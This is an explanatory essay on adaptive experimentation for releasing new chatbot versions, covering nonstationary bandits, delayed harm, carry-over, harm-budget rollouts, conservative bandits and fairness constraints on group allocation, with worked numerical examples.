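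Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, propose a *deconfounded* version of Thompson sampling. The chance of assigning a user to an arm equals the current probability that the arm is best for the whole population the company plans to serve, taking account of when each result came in. On Monday evening, the company may have plenty of data on Monday's users, but the rule keeps trying both arms because their weekend performance is still uncertain.

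In a simulated week with 100 users a day, where the arms' results depended on the day, ordinary Thompson sampling often failed to learn enough to choose a good arm by Sunday. The deconfounded rule chose about as well as an equal split and gave fewer people the worse arms during the week. It works only if the company knows what mix of users or days it is aiming for and its statistical model accounts for the drift.

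Drift can be a reason to change the split. In *Adaptive A/B Testing under Nonstationary Dynamics using State-Space Models*, Shao, Wei and Wang (2026) model each arm's average in one period as depending on its average in the period before. They estimate the effect averaged over time by combining information from neighboring periods, and set the split according to how uncertain each arm's predicted average is. In their simulations, this gave more precise estimates than a fixed split. But like Neyman allocation, the rule is designed for precision, so it could send more traffic to a harmful version.

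### The effect now and the effect so far

The average effect over several weeks may differ from the effect on this week's users. At the first imaginary company, the new version lowered the success rate by 16 points for users who wrote in Vietnamese and raised it by 4 points for everyone else. When 5% of users wrote in Vietnamese, the overall rate rose by 3 points. If an advertising campaign in Vietnam raised that share to 20%, the average effect would fall to zero (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16), although neither version had changed.

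In HeartSteps, a 42-day study of phone messages that suggest physical activity, the average effect similarly obscured a change over time. Sahu and Wells (2026) reanalyzed the data in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*. On average, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half hour by about 14%, which was not statistically significant. But the estimated effect was about 66% at the start and fell to zero after about four weeks.

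An experimenter needs recent data from every arm to estimate the current effect, including arms that a bandit algorithm has almost stopped using. Sahu and Wells propose a policy called TRACE that divides the experiment into blocks. At the start of each block, it assigns a fixed number of people to each arm, regardless of earlier results. A bandit algorithm assigns everyone else and is restarted regularly to discard old results. The confidence interval is calculated from the fixed assignments in the previous block and widened to allow for drift since then.

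They also prove that no policy can do much better in the worst case. Without drift, the regret from keeping the interval at width w grows roughly as 1/w², which is the usual trade-off between regret and precision. With steady drift it grows as 1/w³, because the data also go out of date sooner when the interval must be narrower. The regret grows at this faster rate even if the same arm is best throughout.

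In practice, the guarantee requires either a wide interval or a large reserved share of people. Sahu and Wells simulated three arms and 300,000 people, with success rates that could drift by at most 5 points. By their formulas, TRACE reserves about 5% of people for an interval 40 points wide, and 44% for one 20 points wide. Even the narrower interval is too wide for a company that wants to detect an effect of 3 points.

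This is partly because the guarantee holds at every moment of the experiment, even under the worst drift allowed. Another version of TRACE stops sampling an arm once its interval is narrow enough. In a simulation based on clicks on Yahoo news articles, where the best of five articles changed 11 times, this version balanced lost clicks against accurate estimates better.

If drift is slow, the company can compute a standard confidence interval from all its recent data. In simulations based on HeartSteps, 95% intervals contained the current effect 94% of the time when they used the last seven days of data, but only 86% of the time when they used the last fourteen. It is hard to know how far back to go. Sahu and Wells show that a policy with low regret may use the losing arm too rarely for the company to tell whether drift was slow.

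### Harm that appears weeks later

In the examples so far, the company learns each outcome almost at once. But someone who follows bad advice about medication may not become ill for three weeks. If the first company kept its adaptive split at 95% after the first week, about 187,000 people would get the new version in the three weeks before the first of these illnesses appeared. Recalculating the split every night would not protect any of them from this harm.

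Delays in detecting harm can also make a more harmful version look safer. Suppose the second company's new version harms 3% of people and its old version 2%, with half of the harm visible in the same week and the rest a week later. If the new version gets 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in the second, each version will have had 100,000 conversations by the end of the second week. The company will have seen 1,650 cases of harm with the new version and 1,900 with the old one. The new version looks safer only because most of its users joined in the second week, when half of the harm to them was not yet visible.

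To avoid this, the company should compare people who joined in the same week and have been followed for the same time. The first week's users alone would show the true rates of 3% and 2%. When some outcomes are still unknown, statisticians use survival analysis, which estimates a curve showing the share of people still unharmed after each length of time. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (2026) sets the split to estimate the difference between two such curves as precisely as possible. A chatbot company would have to watch for people who stop using the service because it harmed them. If it loses track of these people and treats them like others who left, it will underestimate the harm.

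Trials with slow outcomes sometimes adapt to a quicker *surrogate* outcome instead. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial for depressive disorder that used one to update a play-the-winner urn. *SLOACI* (Fan, Wang and Wei, 2025) proposes a method for using surrogates in adaptive experiments more generally. A surrogate helps only if it predicts the harm that matters, and a company cannot check this for a new kind of harm until the slow outcomes arrive.

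Waiting for some of the real outcomes can also work. Robertson and colleagues report that urn rules and the designs used with Rosenberger's target lose little power if more than 60% of outcomes are known by the end of recruitment. In a one-week rollout where outcomes take three weeks to appear, none would be known by then. The company could still measure the harm by keeping both randomly assigned groups on their versions until the harm appears. If it launches the new version to everyone after the first week, that version may later harm people in the old version's group.

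### When one conversation affects the next

*Carry-over* is the effect of an earlier assignment on a later outcome. Suppose the new version of a chatbot with memory wrongly notes that a user can take a certain drug, and the next day the old version relies on that note. The company would count the resulting harm against the old version.

Carry-over between conversations can completely hide the harm a new version causes. Suppose both versions harm 2% of people whose previous conversation was with the old version and 3% of those whose previous conversation was with the new one. If the company randomizes each conversation separately, as Khanmigo mostly does, both versions get people with the same mix of previous conversations, so the test finds no difference in harm rates however traffic is split. Yet a full launch would raise the rate from 2% to 3%. Randomly assigning each person to one version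 and keeping them on it would reveal the difference from the second conversation on.

An adaptive rule makes the mixing worse if it randomly reassigns returning users to a version every night. With the adaptive shares from the earlier example, which rose from 50% to 95%, about 86% of people who used the chatbot every day would try both versions during the week. Only about three in a million would never get the new one, leaving almost nobody in whom to measure the effects of the old version alone.

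One solution is to give each person a permanent random number from 0 to 100 and move them to the new version once its share exceeds that number. As long as the share only rises, nobody switches more than once, and 5% of people stay on the old version all week. But if the share falls, some people return to the old version with notes and habits from the new one. Permanent numbers also concentrate the risk on people with low numbers. If Lan has a low number and the new version serves her badly, she gets it every day, while someone with a high number never does.

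Repeated use can also change how well a treatment works. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) studies treatments that lose their effect through repetition and regain it after a break. The declining effect of the HeartSteps messages could be an example. Comparing people within the same week does not solve this, because some of the new version's users may have had it for a month and others for a day. The company would also have to compare people with similar histories of use.

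Deconfounded Thompson sampling does not solve this either, because Qin and Russo assume that assignments do not affect the conditions under which later people arrive. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, study the case where assignments do affect those conditions. The action with the best immediate result may then do worse over time. Their algorithm first chooses actions at random to learn how each one's effects unfold, then commits to a plan.

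Some companies switch all users between versions at different times of day instead of assigning people individually. *Robust Sequential Experimental Design for A/B Testing* (2026) allows for carry-over between these periods by planning each day's assignments together and treating the day as one stage of the experiment. This suits a system that more or less resets overnight. But a chatbot that saved a wrong note about a user on Monday may still be using it on Friday, so the company would need much longer stages or separate groups of users.

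## Can the size of each stage be set from a limit on harm?

A company can first decide how much harm it will accept, then calculate how many people can get the new version within that limit. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, by Li and colleagues, proposes an algorithm that does this.

### From a budget to a number of users

Let H(1) be 1 if a person would come to harm with the new version and 0 if not, and let H(0) be the same for the old version. The cost of a release is its effect on the people who get the new version:

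C = the sum of H(1) − H(0) over everyone who has had the new version so far.

(Li and colleagues count gains instead of harms, so their signs are reversed.) Before the release, the company sets a budget B and a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable chance that C reaches B. Like any effect, C cannot be observed directly, so the algorithm estimates it by comparing people on the two versions.

The company then divides the tolerance among the stages. If the chance of overspending for the first time in stage t is at most Δ(t), the chance of staying within the budget throughout is at least

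(1 − Δ(1)) × (1 − Δ(2)) × … × (1 − Δ(T)).

Two stages with a tolerance of 2.5% each therefore carry a total risk of at most 4.9%. The company doesn't have to fix the number of stages in advance. It can also save some of the risk budget for later stages, which makes sense if it expects to repair the version during the rollout.

Before each stage, the algorithm updates its estimate of each version's average outcome:

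new estimate = (prior mean/σ₀² + sum of outcomes/σ²) / (1/σ₀² + M/σ²).

Here M is the number of people who have used that version, σ² is the variance of one person's outcome, and σ₀² measures how uncertain the company was at the start. As M grows, the data come to outweigh the prior.

Finally, the algorithm makes the next stage as large as possible while keeping the chance that total harm reaches B at or below Δ(t). If outcomes are normally distributed, this requires only solving a quadratic equation. If giving the new version to even one more user would push the chance above Δ(t), nobody gets it in that stage.

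The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half the users, because going beyond half would expose more people and make the estimate less precise. If q is the share of users on the new version, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at q = 1/2. The margin of error is 2.3 times as wide with 5% or 95% of users on the new version as it is with half. Because the algorithm stops at half, it doesn't decide whether to launch the version fully, and its budget doesn't cover harm after the launch.

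### A budget of 100 harmful conversations

Suppose a third company has a million new users at each stage, and each has one conversation. It will accept 100 extra harmful conversations. From past releases, it expects the new version to add no harm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. For now, assume that the added harm rate is the only uncertainty. With a stage tolerance of 2.5%, the company has to plan for a rate 1.96 standard deviations above its estimate, so the first stage can include

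100 / (1.96 × 0.001) ≈ 51,000 users.

Suppose the first stage's results reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 percentage points. The budget covers both stages, so the total number of people on the new version can be at most 100 divided by the sum of the estimated added harm rate and 1.96 × 0.0005. The table shows the resulting limits.

| Estimated added harm after the first stage | Total users allowed on the new version | Second stage |
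|---|---|---|
| −0.10 points | No limit from the budget | 500,000 (half of users) |
| −0.05 points | 208,000 | 157,000 |
| 0 | 102,000 | 51,000 |
| +0.05 points | 68,000 | 17,000 |
| +0.10 points | 50,500 | 0 |

In *Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of the paper, Li, Mao and Bojinov emphasize that the limits loosen if the new version turns out to be safe. The last row shows the opposite case, in which the release stops. Nobody else gets the new version, so the company collects no more data on it, and an unlucky first stage can therefore end a good release.

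The full algorithm also allows for chance differences between people. If 1.6% of conversations end in harm with either version, the new version will harm some users who would have been fine with the old one and spare others whom the old one would have harmed, and these numbers won't cancel exactly. Allowing for this reduces the first stage from 51,000 users to about 38,000.

The prior has an even larger influence. A company that thinks a standard deviation of 0.1 points is realistic has practically ruled out a version that adds a full point of harm. If it released such a version anyway, the 51,000 users in the first stage would have about 510 extra harmful conversations, five times the budget. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the first stage would hold only about 510 users, much like a canary release. Li and colleagues recommend a wide prior for a company that has little information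 on which to base one.

### Where the guarantee held and where it failed

Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users each. They allowed a 5% chance of exceeding the limit on harm, but only about 1.2% of 5,000 runs exceeded it. The result was similar when outcomes were yes-or-no, when they had more extreme values than a bell curve, and when each person's two potential outcomes were correlated.

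The algorithm failed to keep harm within the limit when the new version kept getting worse from stage to stage. It predicts the harm in the next stage from the earlier ones, so its predictions were too low each time. Harm that takes weeks to appear would cause a similar problem, because the stages would grow while little harm had been recorded against the limit.

They also compared the algorithm with the Thall–Wathen rule, a softened form of Thompson sampling, in a test where the new version began worse than the old one and gradually became better. With a small exponent c, the rule gave the new version to too many people at the start, and with a large one it expanded the rollout too slowly. The rule also does not take a budget as an input, so a company that wants a limit would have to add one. In the same test, saving some of the budget or tolerance for later let the algorithm expand the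 rollout faster once the new version had improved.

Another test used summary figures from a six-stage release at LinkedIn, with simulated individual outcomes. One of the algorithm's schedules resembled the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen. The new version's average was at least as high as the old one's in all six stages, so the test provides little evidence of how well the algorithm limits harm from a bad release.

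### LinkedIn's earlier rule

LinkedIn already had a system for setting the size of each stage. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, whose title stands for speed, quality and risk, report that its staff used more than 300 different sequences of stages in 2015. They define the risk of moving to a traffic share q as

risk = size of the relative effect × share of users the change can affect × q.

The second and third factors have minimum values, so a very bad effect counts as too risky even if few people would experience it. The owners of each metric decide how much damage one experiment may do to it in a day. Every day, a statistical test checks whether the risk of moving to 5, 10, 25 or 50% is within that limit, and the system recommends the largest stage that passes.

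This limit resets each day, so a version that does slightly less damage than the limit can keep doing it. Under the algorithm of Li and colleagues, those losses would add up and exhaust the budget. The LinkedIn system also favors speed. It allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a release that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. If the test is still inconclusive after seven days, the system recommends expanding anyway. Under a harm budget, by contrast, greater uncertainty makes the next stage smaller.

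Xu and colleagues replayed the early stages of 484 past experiments. The system recommended taking 71% of them to an even split, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had originally taken. In a separate check of the 5% stage, every recommendation to expand after one day still held after a week. The advice was therefore consistent, but its accuracy could not be tested because nobody knew which changes were harmful.

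They also point out that a small stage can cost more than a large one. Suppose a change reduces revenue by 1%. Giving it to 10% of users for two weeks affects the equivalent of 1.4 days of all traffic, while giving it to half of users for two days affects the equivalent of one day. The first test loses more revenue, and only the second is likely to detect the loss. A company with a harm budget could make the same mistake by using it up slowly on stages too small to detect a problem.

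### When the harm falls on one group

A limit on total harm does not limit how much of that harm falls on one group. If one group makes up 2% of the 51,000 first-stage users, it has about 1,020 people. If all 100 extra harmful conversations happen to them, about one in ten is harmed, and the company is still within its limit.

Harm to the group can exceed C, because C is a net figure. If the new version also prevents 100 harmful conversations among the other 50,000 users, 200 people in the group can come to harm before C reaches 100. The same applies to the first company's chatbot, which helps fewer Vietnamese writers but more people overall. If that company set a budget for lost successes, the estimated net loss would soon be negative, and the budget would not stop the release from growing to half of users. At that point, 40 fewer Vietnamese writers would get help each day.

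The company could give each group its own budget. Suppose the third company allows the 2% group ten extra harmful conversations. With the same prior and noise, about 800 of its members could get the new version in the first stage. The total budget already limits that stage to about 750 of them, so this protection would not slow the rollout.

But a company usually knows less about a small group than about its users as a whole. If the standard deviation for the group is 1 point instead of 0.1, the number of its members who can get the new version falls to about 380. The company can keep the group at that number while it expands the rollout to everyone else. If every group must have the same share of its members on the new version, the whole first stage shrinks by half, to about 19,000 people.

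Setting a group's budget in proportion to its size hardly works, although it seems fair. A group that makes up 2% of users would get two of the 100 harmful conversations in the budget, and chance can easily produce that many. The formula then allows about 30 members of the group in the first stage, which is too few to learn much about the version. The formula's bell-curve approximation is also poor at that size. If the same share of every group were enrolled, the release would begin with 1,500 users instead of 38,000.

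If each of 50 separate groups has a 2.5% tolerance for exceeding its harm budget, the chance of exceeding at least one budget in a single stage could be as high as 72%. Stricter tolerances would reduce that chance but make the stages smaller. A company can set budgets only for groups it can identify.

Li and colleagues also allow other definitions of cost, such as the worst effect across several business metrics. The version of the algorithm that allows this doesn't assume bell curves, so it uses a more cautious probability bound. In the simplified example, that bound would allow only about 16,000 users in the first stage instead of 51,000. Taking the worst metric for each user still wouldn't limit the harm done to any one group, because the algorithm adds up the costs over all users.

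### Limits on launches and on repeated updates

After reaching an even split, the company still has to decide whether to launch. Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral Is Not Free*, propose a limit for launches at Meta that are meant to leave users' experience unchanged, such as moving to cheaper infrastructure. Many companies approve such changes if the confidence interval includes zero, so the noisiest experiments pass most easily. The paper instead calculates

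expected loss = chance of harm × average size of the harm if there is any.

If the estimated effect is zero and its standard deviation is s, the expected loss is about 0.4s, so more uncertainty makes a launch harder to approve. For the third company, a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points gives an expected loss of 0.02 percentage points, or 200 harmful conversations per million users.

At Meta, a rule that blocked launches with an expected loss above 1% of the metric matched an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments. But Alcain and colleagues chose the threshold to fit those decisions, only three of which were rejections. When they left out each experiment in turn, the method approved all 14 launches the committee had approved but blocked only two of the three it had rejected.

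A company that retrains its model often may want to limit harm across many releases. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) schedules updates in advance so that the expected number of harmful ones stays within a set limit. In its theory, making the limit ten times stricter adds a fixed amount to the typical wait between updates instead of multiplying it. However, an update counts as harmful only if it lowers the population average, and a tiny decline counts as much as a severe one. An update that raised the average but failed Vietnamese writers would not count.

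### Staying close to the old version

*Conservative bandits* limit losses relative to the old version instead of setting a fixed total. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require that, after every person t,

sum of the success rates of the versions used so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × the old version's success rate.

For the first company, whose old version helps 70% of 10,000 daily users, α = 1% allows an expected loss of 70 successes a day. The limit applies from the first user onward, so the company can't exceed it early and make up for the losses later.

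The Conservative UCB algorithm picks the version with the highest optimistic estimate, but gives the next person the old version if the total could fall below the limit were the chosen version as bad as the data allow. Each person on the old version adds 0.7 points (1% of 70%) to the margin above the limit. At the start, the new version might help nobody, so a single trial could reduce the margin by 69.3 points and has to wait until 99 people have used the old version. Once the company is confident that the new version helps at least 60% of people, it needs about 13 people on the old version for each one on the new. Once it is confident of more than 69.3%, the limit no longer restricts the new version.

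This keeps the total above the limit at all times, with a probability the company chooses in advance. The added regret is at most proportional to 1/α, so halving α can double it. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

The proof assumes that each version's success rate stays constant. Wu and colleagues also cover the case where the new versions' results change arbitrarily, but they still require the old version's reward to stay fixed, and their bound on the reward lost to safety is higher. Both versions would get worse during a health scare like the one at the second company.

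Some later work, including *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), also assumes that the company knows exactly how well the old version performs. Wu and colleagues showed how to estimate that performance during the experiment. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that setting separate bounds for the two versions can count the same estimation error twice. In experiments, the algorithm returned to the old version much less often when it bounded the difference directly. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the percentage with a limit on total expected loss that grows only with the logarithm of time. This is closer to a fixed harm budget, which doesn't increase with the company's traffic.

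For people like Lan, the main weakness is again that the requirement applies to the average. If everyone used the new version, the first company's success rate would be 73%, well above the required 69.3%. Even if the new version helped no Vietnamese writers at all, the rate would be 70.3%. The company could therefore meet the requirement indefinitely through other users' gains while the new version failed the whole group.

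### A limit for each decision

Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, when choosing the quality of video uploads at Facebook. Higher quality makes uploads less reliable. A limit on average reliability could leave some uploads unaffected while making others fail more often, so they applied the limit to each decision separately. Their algorithm draws one plausible model of the outcomes, rules out any option that would be too unreliable under that model, and picks the best remaining option.

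In 1,000 simulated problems, a conservative bandit with a cumulative limit broke the per-decision limit more than 40% of the time when α was large. A version that enforced the limit with strict confidence bounds never broke it but hardly moved away from the old policy. The algorithm by Daulton and colleagues learned to stay within the limit most of the time and still improved results. However, it sometimes broke the limit while learning, and they do not prove that it is safe. It would help Lan only if its model included language and had data from enough Vietnamese conversations.

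Other designs try to guarantee the limit from the start. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires every action's expected reward to be close to the old policy's, and argues that in medicine this would prevent harm to any single patient. This requirement would limit each patient's expected loss, but a treatment with a good expected result can still harm some patients.

These methods usually learn by making small changes to an action known to be safe. The method in *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), for example, adds a small random change to that action when it has too little data. This works for a dose or a price, but a company with two finished models has no intermediate version to try. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) notes that one such method can handle separate options like these only if it chooses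 among them at random and limits just the average risk, which still exposes people to the unsafe option.

A chatbot can also show two answers and ask which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) adapts the cumulative limit to this kind of feedback. Comparisons show which answer is better but not how good either one is, so an older safety test can keep rejecting new options however much data it collects. The paper's algorithm instead measures each answer by its chance of beating the best one available. When it gets close to the limit, it shows the old version's answer next to a new one, so it can keep learning. But the limit counts only the better answer in each pair, so a user might still see a dangerous answer beside a good one and have no way to tell which to follow.

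## What do envy-free and welfare-aware designs guarantee each group?

A fourth company's chatbot has 10,000 users a day, and its current version helps 70% of them, whatever their age. A new version helps only 60% of people over 65, who make up 5% of users, and 72% of everybody else. The average effect is

0.95 × (+2 points) + 0.05 × (−10 points) = +1.4 points.

As at the first company, an adaptive rule that pools everyone's results follows this average. If the company splits users equally on the first day and the results match the true rates, Thompson sampling gives the new version to about 94% of users on the second day, including about 470 of the 500 people over 65. More data would raise that share, because the new version is better on average. The average would turn negative only if the older users lost more than 38 points or made up more than a sixth of all users.

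The simplest remedy is a separate rule for each group. With 250 users over 65 on each version on the first day, a separate Thompson rule would give the new version to only about 1% of them on the second day. This works less well for a smaller group. If only 50 people over 65 used the chatbot each day, about 23% of them would get the new version on the second day, and in nearly a quarter of such releases the first day's results would wrongly favor the new version.

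Separate rules can also give groups very different odds of being assigned to each arm, for reasons unrelated to their welfare. Neyman allocation, for example, assigns more people to the arm with the more variable results, even if that arm harms them. In *Fair Adaptive Experiments*, Wei, Ma and Wang (2023) propose a design that still aims for a precise estimate but limits what the experimenter may do to each group to get one.

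### Precision within limits

Let e(j) be the chance that a member of group j gets the new version, p(j) the group's share of users, and τ(j) the effect of the new version on the group. The variances of the group's outcomes are σ²(j, 1) with the new version and σ²(j, 0) with the old one. If the company knew everything except the best values of e, it would choose them to minimize

Σ p(j) × [σ²(j, 1)/e(j) + σ²(j, 0)/(1 − e(j))].

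This is the part of the variance of the estimated average effect that depends on the allocation. The design minimizes it subject to three constraints, which use limits c₁ and c₂ that the company sets in advance.

| Constraint | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | −c₁ ≤ e(j) − e(k) ≤ c₁ | No two groups' chances differ by more than c₁ |
| Welfare | log[e(j)/(1 − e(j))] × τ(j) ≥ 0 | A group that benefits has at least a 50% chance of the new version, and a group that is worse off has at most 50% |
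| Feasibility | c₂ ≤ e(j) ≤ 1 − c₂ | Every group keeps some people on each version |

The welfare constraint depends on the sign of the logarithm, which is positive when e(j) is above one half and negative when it is below. An equal split makes the logarithm zero, so it always satisfies the constraint, no matter how badly a group does on the new version.

The company does not know the effects or variances at the start, so in the first stage users in every group have a 50% chance of getting each version. It then estimates each group's effect, variances and share of users, solves the minimization with these estimates, and uses the resulting chances in the next stage. It repeats this after every stage. At the end, it calculates confidence intervals for each group's effect and for the average effect.

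During the experiment, the design loosens the welfare constraint slightly. With N people so far, it requires only that

log[e(j)/(1 − e(j))] × (estimated effect) ≥ −√(log N / N).

Without this slack, if the versions were equally good for a group, its estimated effect would still be slightly positive or negative by chance, and the constraint would force its allocation to the corresponding side of 50%. The slack shrinks as N grows, but more slowly than the error in the estimated effect, so for a group with no effect, the constraint eventually stops affecting the allocation, which can then settle. A second form of the slack divides the estimated effect by its estimated standard deviation, so that the constraint is looser when the estimate is noisier.

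Wei and colleagues prove that the errors in the estimated effects and variances shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and that the share of each group that gets the treatment approaches the share that someone with perfect knowledge would have chosen. They also prove that the estimates follow a bell curve in large experiments, so the usual 95% intervals are valid at the planned end without inverse probability weighting.

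The proofs assume that people's characteristics and potential outcomes have the same distribution throughout, so the results may not hold if that distribution drifts. They also assume that each outcome arrives before the next decision, that extreme outcomes are not too common, and that no group's share of users is close to zero. There must also be many stages of similar size, and a company that recalculates its split once a night for a week has only seven.

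### Where the gain in precision comes from

The first simulation in the paper has two groups of equal size. The treatment lowers the average outcome by 3 in one group and raises it by 2 in the other. In the harmed group, the standard deviation of the outcome is 2.5 with the treatment and 1.5 without it, so Neyman allocation treats

2.5 / (2.5 + 1.5) = 62.5%

of the group. In the helped group the standard deviations are 1.2 and 3.5, and Neyman allocation treats only 25.5%. It thus gives the treatment to most of the people it harms and withholds it from most of the people it helps.

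The exact welfare constraint caps the harmed group's allocation at 50% and requires at least 50% for the helped group. Precision alone would favor more than 50% for the harmed group and less than 50% for the helped group, so the best allowed allocation is a fixed 50% for each, which needs no adaptive algorithm. Yet Wei and colleagues report that their design estimated the average effect more precisely than a fixed equal split did.

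The slack can explain the difference. The simulation enrolls 40 people in the first stage and then one at a time, up to about 440. The table shows the share of each group that the loosened constraint would let the design treat, calculated from the true effects and ignoring the envy limit.

| Form of slack | Harmed group after 40 people | Helped group after 40 people | Harmed group after 440 | Helped group after 440 |
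|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 52.5% | 46.2% | 51.0% | 48.5% |
| Scaled by the standard deviation | 62.5% | 25.5% | about 56% | about 40% |

With the scaled slack, the welfare constraint has no effect after the first 40 people. In both cases the design gains precision by treating more of the harmed group and fewer of the helped group than the exact constraint allows. The slack and the precision gain both disappear as the experiment grows.

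A second simulation has five groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and measures each effect as the log of the ratio of the two arms' success rates. Estimating this precisely requires more data from the arm with the lower success rate. In one group, the treatment cuts the success rate from 60% to 10%, yet optimizing only for precision would assign 79% of that group to the treatment. The constrained design was again more precise than an equal split, and its allocations were less extreme than those of an adaptive rule without the constraints.

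At the fourth company, the difference in success rates is the natural measure, and the variances hardly differ, so Neyman allocation would give the new version to 51.7% of older users and 49.5% of the others. The exact constraints would change both shares to 50%, which is the A/B test the company could have run without the algorithm.

### A floor under the harmed group's exposure

The constraints also limit how much any design that satisfies them can protect people. If one group benefits from the new version, its chance of getting it must be at least 0.5. Another group's chance can be at most c₁ lower. So if the new version harms that other group,

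e(harmed) ≥ e(helped) − c₁ ≥ 0.5 − c₁.

With an envy limit of 0.1, at least 40% of the harmed group must get the new version, even if the company is certain that it harms them. At most 60% of the helped group can get it, because the harmed group's share can't exceed 50%. The table compares what this means for the 500 people over 65 who use the fourth company's chatbot each day.

| Policy | Share on the new version | People over 65 exposed per day | Fewer of them helped per day |
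|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Thompson sampling, second day | 94% | 470 | 47 |
| Best allocation under the exact constraints | 50% | 250 | 25 |
| Lowest share allowed with an envy limit of 0.1 | 40% | 200 | 20 |
| Separate Thompson sampling, second day | 1% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Canary release to 1% of all users | 1% | 5 | 0.5 |

The constraints roughly halve the exposure that pooled Thompson sampling would cause, but the canary exposes only one-fortieth as many older users as the 40% minimum. The canary satisfies any envy limit because every group has the same 1% chance of getting the new version. However, it violates the welfare constraint for the other 95% of users, who would be better off with the new version and must have at least a 50% chance of getting it.

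An envy limit can make things worse for the harmed group. Suppose precision required giving the new version to only 25% of that group and to 50% of everyone else. An envy limit of 0.1 would raise the harmed group's share to 40%. A limit of 0.49 would allow a share as low as 1%, but it would rule out very little.

The constraint compares groups' chances of getting the same version, while economists define envy by what people want. If older users are better off with the old version, a 1% chance of the new one gives them no reason to envy younger users with a 99% chance. A limit on differences in groups' chances of getting the version that is better for them would allow that allocation, since both groups would have a 99% chance of getting it. But the company would first have to learn which version is better for each group. Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that the design mainly serves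 the experimenter's interest in estimating an effect, rather than the participants' interests.

### When equal chances are the right aim

A lottery is a good way to share something that everyone wants but not everyone can have. Development Impact's *Incorporating participant welfare and ethics into RCTs* describes this as a standard defense of randomized trials of aid programs, whose budgets rarely cover the whole target population. The argument is weaker for software, because giving one user the new version does not normally prevent another from getting it.

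Equal chances also make sense under equipoise, when nobody knows which option is better. Chien, Deliu and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials*, point out that equal allocation spreads the benefits and burdens of a trial uniformly. On the first day of a rollout, the company may not know which option is better for any group, but by the second day it may know for some.

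Keeping the odds equal can cause serious harm. In a trial that Chien and colleagues describe, 239 pregnant women with HIV received the drug zidovudine and 238 received a placebo. Sixteen newborns in the zidovudine arm and 52 in the placebo arm tested positive for the virus at least once. Later researchers found that a suitable adaptive design could have spared 11 newborns without much loss of efficiency. But all the women had the same interest in getting the better treatment, so the trial supports adaptive allocation more than it supports giving different groups different odds.

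Limiting differences between groups is useful because protecting a group can turn into excluding it. Researchers have long kept pregnant women out of vaccine trials to protect them and their babies, including during the 2018 Ebola outbreak and the COVID-19 pandemic. As a result, pregnant women may have to go without a vaccine or take one that nobody has tested in pregnancy. Similarly, if a company kept people over 65 on the old version of a model as a precaution, they could have to go without the new version or use one that nobody has tested with people their age.

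This suggests using the constraint early and dropping it later. While a group's effect is uncertain, giving groups similar chances of getting the new version keeps the company from neglecting one group or experimenting on it more than on others. Those chances can be low, as in a 1% canary that includes every group equally. Once there is good evidence that the new version harms one group and helps another, similar chances only keep people on the version that is worse for them.

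### A minimum share of every version

The algorithm in *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the best arm in each group with as few people as possible, instead of estimating the average effect. It is a *track-and-stop* method. After each person, it calculates which split between arms within each group would most quickly rule out the possibility that another arm is best. It assigns people at random in a way that tracks those splits, stops once the evidence is strong enough, and picks the arm with the highest average in each group.

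The fairness constraint is a minimum share q for every arm in every group. If the fourth company set q at 10%, at least 50 people over 65 would be expected to get the new version each day for as long as the test ran. The minimum guarantees each group access to a good arm, but also exposure to a harmful one. The company can set a different minimum for each combination of group and arm, so it could choose zero wherever it suspected harm, but the algorithm would still assign some people there to explore.

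In return, the company gets better data. The paper's bound on the error in an arm's estimated average shrinks as the minimum share and the group's size grow. A minimum can also slow the search for the best arm, because it assigns people to arms that no longer need testing. Gan and colleagues prove that a minimum share of q multiplies the theoretical number of people needed by at most 1/q, which is 100 for a minimum of 1%.

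The guarantee about mistakes is weaker for small groups. It requires that

Σ (group's share of users) × Pr(wrong choice for that group) ≤ δ.

With δ = 5%, a group that makes up 3% of users can get the wrong version every time, because it contributes 3 points to the sum and leaves 2 for everybody else's errors. To ensure the group gets the wrong version at most 5% of the time, the company would have to set δ at 0.15%. By the paper's lower bound, this takes about 3.2 times as many people.

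The algorithm is stricter than its guarantee requires. After t people in a test of K arms, it compares the weighted sum of the remaining doubt about each group with δ/t^(3K), a tiny number, so it needs strong evidence even in small groups before it stops. But it applies one stopping rule to all groups together, which creates another danger. By the paper's formulas, the fourth company's test would last about five weeks, mainly because a gain of 2 points is hard to confirm this strictly.

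With only two versions and similar variances, a nearly equal split identifies the better one fastest. People over 65 would therefore have about 8,600 conversations with the new version during the test, and about 860 fewer of those conversations would succeed than with the old version. An ordinary test would clearly show a 10-point loss in that group within days, but the algorithm cannot remove one group from the experiment while the test continues for another.

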